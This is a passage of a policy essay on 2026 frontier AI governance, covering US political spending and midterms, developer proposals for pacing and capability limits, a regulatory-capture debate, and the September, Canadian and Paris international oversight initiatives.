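| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own account | A light national standard in place of state laws |
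| Meta's campaign groups | Meta | About $65 million planned, mostly for state races | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic | Candidates who favor AI safeguards |

Anthropic's donation meant that money tied to two leading developers was funding opposite sides, although Brockman gave personally and not on behalf of OpenAI. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It already published much of what the state laws require, so a law that made its competitors do the same would cost it relatively little.

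Industry groups did poorly in the November elections and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results reflect the general swing to the Democrats more than voters' views on frontier AI rules. A group's record also depends on the races it chooses, because a group that backs safe incumbents will usually win.

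The threat of a hostile advertising campaign can influence a governor or senator even if the advertisements don't work. That threat is probably weaker after a poor election for the industry's groups. Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

### The leading developers ask for rules

By then several heads of frontier companies were asking for regulation themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

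Amodei set out possible legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan and the EU Code both include risk assessment and outside testing, but the AI Office has not clearly been given the power to stop training.

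On 30 November Altman and Brockman made a different proposal, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought that using it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior. If a regulator adopted the measure, a dangerous model could fall well below the limit.

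Brockman helped fund a group that attacked the sponsor of a state disclosure law, then proposed limits that would constrain his own company far more than that law did. He may object to state regulation but accept national or international rules, or the summer's break-ins may have changed his mind, or both. Either way, AI companies don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of regulation.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture".

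### Is it regulatory capture?

The charge rests on the idea that companies often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of this theory in 1971. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, applied it to government approval of AI models. He quoted the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote of utilities that "regulation has often been sought because of the inconvenience of competition".

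The mechanism depends on fixed costs. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would spend half. The large company might even profit from the rule. If the rule had a 10 percent chance of keeping out a rival that would have cost the company $1 billion in profit, the expected benefit would be $100 million, twice what it paid to comply.

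Lyons does not doubt that Altman's worries about safety are genuine. But a chief executive can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so it is better to judge the rule by its effects than by the executive's motives.

Amodei's plan fits the theory poorly if it covers only companies at the frontier, as he proposes. The Frontier Act shows how a statute could do this. Its most expensive duties would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, and the under secretary could raise those thresholds but not lower them. A startup would avoid most of the costs Lyons describes, but a company about to cross a threshold would face a sudden increase.

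The waiting period would also hurt the leaders most if it applied only to models much stronger than those already in use. Anthropic would have to pause while its competitors caught up. If every developer had to wait after each large improvement to its own model, however weak that model was, the rule would help preserve the leaders' advantage. The wording of the clause that sets when developers must wait would be a good test of whether the law served the public or the companies that had asked for it.

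The charge is stronger against Altman and Brockman's proposal, though for a different reason. An agreement among competitors to limit how good their products become resembles a cartel. It could spare the leading labs the cost of racing one another, and antitrust law might block it unless Congress authorized it. The proposed measure also came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A government body could reduce both problems by choosing the measure and setting the limits itself.

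Officials with the power to block models might also use it to favor one company over another. Washington's existing secret framework is more vulnerable to this than a statute would be, because competitors can't see the rules and no court has reviewed them. Under the Frontier Act, the secretary of commerce would have to give reasons for an order and bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. Venture capital firms profit when the companies they fund can grow without new costs. Sacks and his allies in the White House also worked for preemption, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The theory of capture predicts that an industry will seek laws written for its benefit, and preemption without a real federal standard would be such a law.

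Lyons would rather rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model without a legal order. CSIS draws the opposite lesson, because nothing obliged Anthropic to hold the model back and another company might have released it. CSIS has the better argument on catastrophic risk, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic as it could the victims of an ordinary product defect.

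### What the new Congress can and cannot do

The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so Thune will no longer lead the majority and Cruz will no longer chair the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

The new majorities cannot pass a frontier law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans. Congress also cannot negotiate an agreement with the EU or order the president to trust European testers.

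Democrats in Congress can bargain over preemption because Trump wants to displace state laws and now needs their votes to do it by statute. They want binding federal duties, which need his signature. A deal would probably look like the Frontier Act, with preemption in exchange for audits, incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous models. Its supporters could attach it to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The companies that have asked for federal rules could help by telling Republicans that they would accept such a deal, or wreck it by holding out for preemption with weaker duties.

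Congress can take some useful steps without passing a frontier AI law. Committees can subpoena OpenAI's records of the summer's break-ins and ask officials why the White House testing framework is secret. They can publish what they learn, apart from classified material, so that the EU's AI Office can read it. Congress can also raise CAISI's budget in a spending bill and require it to resume publishing its research. Trump would have to sign the bill, but he seems unlikely to veto a whole spending package over a small testing center.

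The AI Office's staff could also tell a committee which of the developers' answers to the office's information requests were useful and which were too vague to check. They would do better to offer this as technical evidence than to recommend the AI Act as a model, since many of the Republicans whose votes a bill needs see European regulation as an example to avoid.

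## International oversight proposals of autumn 2026, made without Washington

While Congress argued over a federal AI law, other governments began to plan international oversight of frontier models without the United States. In autumn 2026 they issued two declarations, and Canada proposed a new international body to test models. Neither declaration is binding, and the body doesn't exist yet. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the second, so three large American companies have accepted the same aims for testing as European governments, although their own government did not join.

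| | Call for control, September | Technology Stability Board | Paris declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation | The board evaluates models before release | A common evaluation framework; developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Common standards | Governments coordinate them | The board helps set norms | Shared technical standards; test results in one format |
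| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | No details | Signatories see value in classifying them alike and sharing warnings |
| Verification | A possible international institution | No details | Named as an aim, with no method |
| Signatories | Leaders from 20 countries and the Commission president | None | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list |
| Legal force | None | None | None |

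### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the call on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Støre recruited at least one signatory, Canada's Mark Carney, by text message. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in", according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

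News reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as Commission president. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Another country may have joined overnight, since the call remains open, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

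The Finnish list includes only eight of the EU's 27 member states, among them Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. France's absence, the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, probably doesn't mean it opposed the idea. President Macron had been discussing AI regulation with Carney, the French government had asked the UN Security Council to take up the subject, and Macron hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later.

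The call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It doesn't say who should make the testing mandatory. The EU's Code of Practice already comes close to what the call asks for, although companies don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

The call also includes a request that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The Commission could start on this without the United States, since the AI Act already allows such exchanges.

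The call's most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain levels of capability. It doesn't define those levels, and governments would have to agree on test methods first, because the joint tests of 2024 and 2025 showed that competent testers can give the same model quite different scores.

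### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September Carney suggested creating an international body for "technology stability", modeled on the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, and had spoken to other G20 countries about AI safety the previous Friday. Solomon said the proposed body would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

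Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 created it at a summit in London in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, including the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve. They agree on standards, watch for new risks and review how well each country has kept its commitments. The board's decisions don't legally bind its members, and it leaves bank inspections to national supervisors.

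Carney and Solomon therefore seem to have described different institutions. A board modeled on the financial one would coordinate national testing bodies, much as the International Network does, but with the backing of ministers. Solomon's board would judge unreleased models itself, so it would need access to them, and most of the companies that could provide it are American. The coordinating board is much more realistic because it could begin with the countries that already run testing institutes, and Washington could join later without giving an international body access to any model.

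The big financial centers belonged to the Financial Stability Board from the start, so its members supervised most of the banks they were worried about. A technology board without the United States would lack comparable oversight of AI developers, because its members would mostly buy frontier models from abroad.

In late September Solomon suggested that Canada was not taking a leading role internationally, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The plan has won some support in Europe. In November The Future Society and two other groups sent EU leaders an open letter asking them to back the board, according to Uuk.

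### The Paris declaration

Macron's meeting on 9 November produced a longer and more detailed text. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it a declaration.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies and four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and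 Synthesia.

Neither list includes the United States, China, Germany, Google, Meta or xAI. The European Commission is also missing, even though von der Leyen had signed the September call. Its absence weakens the declaration, because the Commission's AI Office is the one body in Europe that can compel frontier developers to do much of what the text describes.

Eight of the ten members of the International Network have backed at least one of the two declarations, counting von der Leyen's signature as the EU's. The United States and South Korea have backed neither.

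#### What the signatories promised

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, which are also the main dangers covered by the EU Code and the American state laws. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and benchmarking tools.

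The standard format may be the most useful promise in the text. A form with fields for how a company scored refusals and how many attempts it allowed would make results easier to compare, and the company could fill it in without giving anyone access to a model.

Developers also promise to install shutdown mechanisms for models under their control, including during training and internal use. This goes beyond what the AI Act clearly requires, since lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers a model that a company only tests. The text defends open-weight development but also recognizes the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's safeguards.

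The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". An American company could say that its existing arrangement is to let US officials test first, and so keep the promise without showing a European government any model before release.

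The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. This wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in whether or not the AI Act did. But the signatories do not promise to send reports, and the text only proposes to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

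The Dutch version, unlike the Canadian one, lists verification among the subjects that need immediate results. The rest of the declaration does not specify who would verify what. Independent evaluators could do some of the verification if developers gave them enough access, but the promise on outside testing is weak.

Governments also promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and they recognized that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

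The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. CeSIA is right that the text lacks legal force. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but that means little in a country whose authorities have done neither. In the EU, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral had already accepted more detailed duties by signing the Code. The declaration adds more in countries such as Canada and Japan, which the AI Act doesn't cover.

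### The American case against international rules

On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, The Canadian Press reported. A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally, arguing that progress depends on sovereign nations and free citizens, not on bureaucratic management.

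The other part of the argument is competition with China. Støre, a critic, paraphrased Trump's view as "The only thing that matters is beating China". The worry behind that view is reasonable. If American companies obeyed an international limit and Chinese companies secretly broke it, the United States could lose its lead and the world would be no safer. A treaty that slowed development would need reliable verification in both China and the United States.

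This is a good argument against an unverifiable limit on development, but a much weaker one against the Paris declaration, which asks companies to test their models, publish the results and report trouble. The US government itself asks developers for access to new models before release, so it can't think testing inherently threatens American leadership. It seems to object to foreigners having authority over the tests.

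China's willingness to accept oversight would also need to be tested in practice. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it signed neither declaration, and no Chinese company is on the Paris lists.

The White House has a domestic alternative, a "morally binding" commitment that Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed at a White House lunch on 29 September. Görgen (2026), a critic of the arrangement, writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that it recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can punish a company. The Paris declaration has no penalties either, but it gives national authorities and independent evaluators a role in oversight.

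In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, many of them at American companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development if necessary. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

### Would a US-led coalition be easier?

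At the G7 summit in Evian in June, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked governments to set global AI standards and not to leave their responsibility to companies like his. Macron announced there that several democratic powers, which he did not name, would begin building a platform for common standards, according to the Norwegian news agency NTB's *Macron*.

By mid-July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each published a plan for regulation. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role.

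Such a coalition would solve the access problem, because the government that can block foreign testing would be running it. The companies would also have a regulator they know, probably one less strict than the AI Office. Europeans would have to accept that the leading member could change the terms at will, as it did in June when it cut off Anthropic's foreign users without warning. Before joining, they would be wise to ask for written rights to test models.

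The administration already has a coalition, but it mainly concerns supply chains. Pax Silica, launched in 2025, aims to secure minerals and other supplies for AI and to reduce dependence on China. Norway joined in May 2026, as Reuters reported in *Norway joins US-led effort to secure AI supply chains* (2026), and the EU followed in June. Norway also organized the September call, so its government evidently sees no need to choose between that effort and Washington's coalition.

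In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, which it wanted members to endorse in San Francisco on the 15th. EU countries raised concerns about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The last concern is understandable, because Washington has already used the general wording of the Turnberry trade deal to press for weaker European rules and could use a vague clause in the pact the same way.

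### The G7, the G20 and the UN after the midterms

Von der Leyen had begun looking for other partners before the American elections. In her annual address in September, she called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

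After the Democrats won Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global pact that would include the United States. Uuk summarizes a Financial Times report saying the EU hopes a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. Von der Leyen saw an opening to raise global AI rules with Congress, though she expected this to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

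The hope seems premature, since the president conducts foreign policy and Trump remains in office until January 2029.

The G7 is small and includes most of the governments with strong testing institutes, but its talks have not yet produced a stability board. On 3 December, ten weeks after he raised the idea with his counterparts, Solomon was still saying that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The G7 chair also passes from France to the United States in January, so an administration that rejects global AI governance will set the agenda for 2027.

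The United States, which has held the G20 presidency in 2026, used a September meeting to urge governments not to write new AI rules. Britain holds the presidency next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, Stanciuc reported in September. After the Paris meeting, Britain still planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance, among other things, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

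The G20 includes both China and the United States, which makes it the better forum for a broad agreement but also makes agreement harder to reach, since members decide by consensus. Britain could probably get agreement on something modest, such as a common description of a serious incident, but a body with power over unreleased models would need Trump's support.

The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, but the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution. The General Assembly can create advisory bodies by majority vote and has already set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. These could help countries without their own testers understand the risks, but neither can require a company to open a model to inspection.

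### Can companies cooperate with Europe without Washington?

The Paris approach may be the most practical one available for at least the next two years. American companies don't normally need their government's permission to publish their test results or to warn a foreign government about a problem. For example, OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before it told the public. But companies do need Washington's tolerance to give foreigners a new model, as the events of June and September showed. The table uses those events to assess what companies could offer under the declaration.

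| What the company offers | If Washington doesn't object | If Washington asks it to hold back | Under export controls like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | Yes | Probably | Yes, without controlled technical details |
| Summary of its test results | Yes | Probably | Yes, without controlled technical details |
| Access to a model on sale in Europe | Yes | Yes, because the AI Office can demand it | No |
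| Access to an unreleased model | Yes, if the company is willing | Probably not | No |

The declaration could therefore do a good deal to improve reporting and make results comparable, even if the White House ignores it. It could also help Europeans prepare, because if OpenAI and Anthropic publish results in the same format, the AI Office can see which abilities each company did and didn't test, and ask them better questions under the AI Act.

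The declaration fails when European governments most need it, in the weeks before a dangerous model is released. Britain signed it about six weeks after the White House asked companies to make the British institute wait for new models. Anthropic, which appears to have complied with that request, also signed. If the White House made the same request again, Anthropic could comply without clearly breaking the declaration. If the Commerce Department issued another export order, Anthropic would have to obey, regardless of what it had signed in Paris.

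Google's absence is another weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic may hesitate to publish awkward results or report every near miss if a leading competitor hasn't promised to do the same. But Google has signed the EU Code, so the AI Office could reduce the imbalance by asking every signatory to use the same format.

European governments have some influence over Washington on access because Washington wants them to endorse the wider Pax Silica. In return, they could ask for a written assurance that American review of a new model will end by a fixed date, after which allied institutes may test it. A future administration could withdraw the assurance, but that would be more public than the request officials made to companies in September to exclude the British institute.

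The companies could promise to tell the other signatories whenever a government asks them to delay or refuse an evaluation, unless the law forbids disclosure. Such requests would then be harder to hide, and European governments would at least know that a model was coming and that their testers had not evaluated it.
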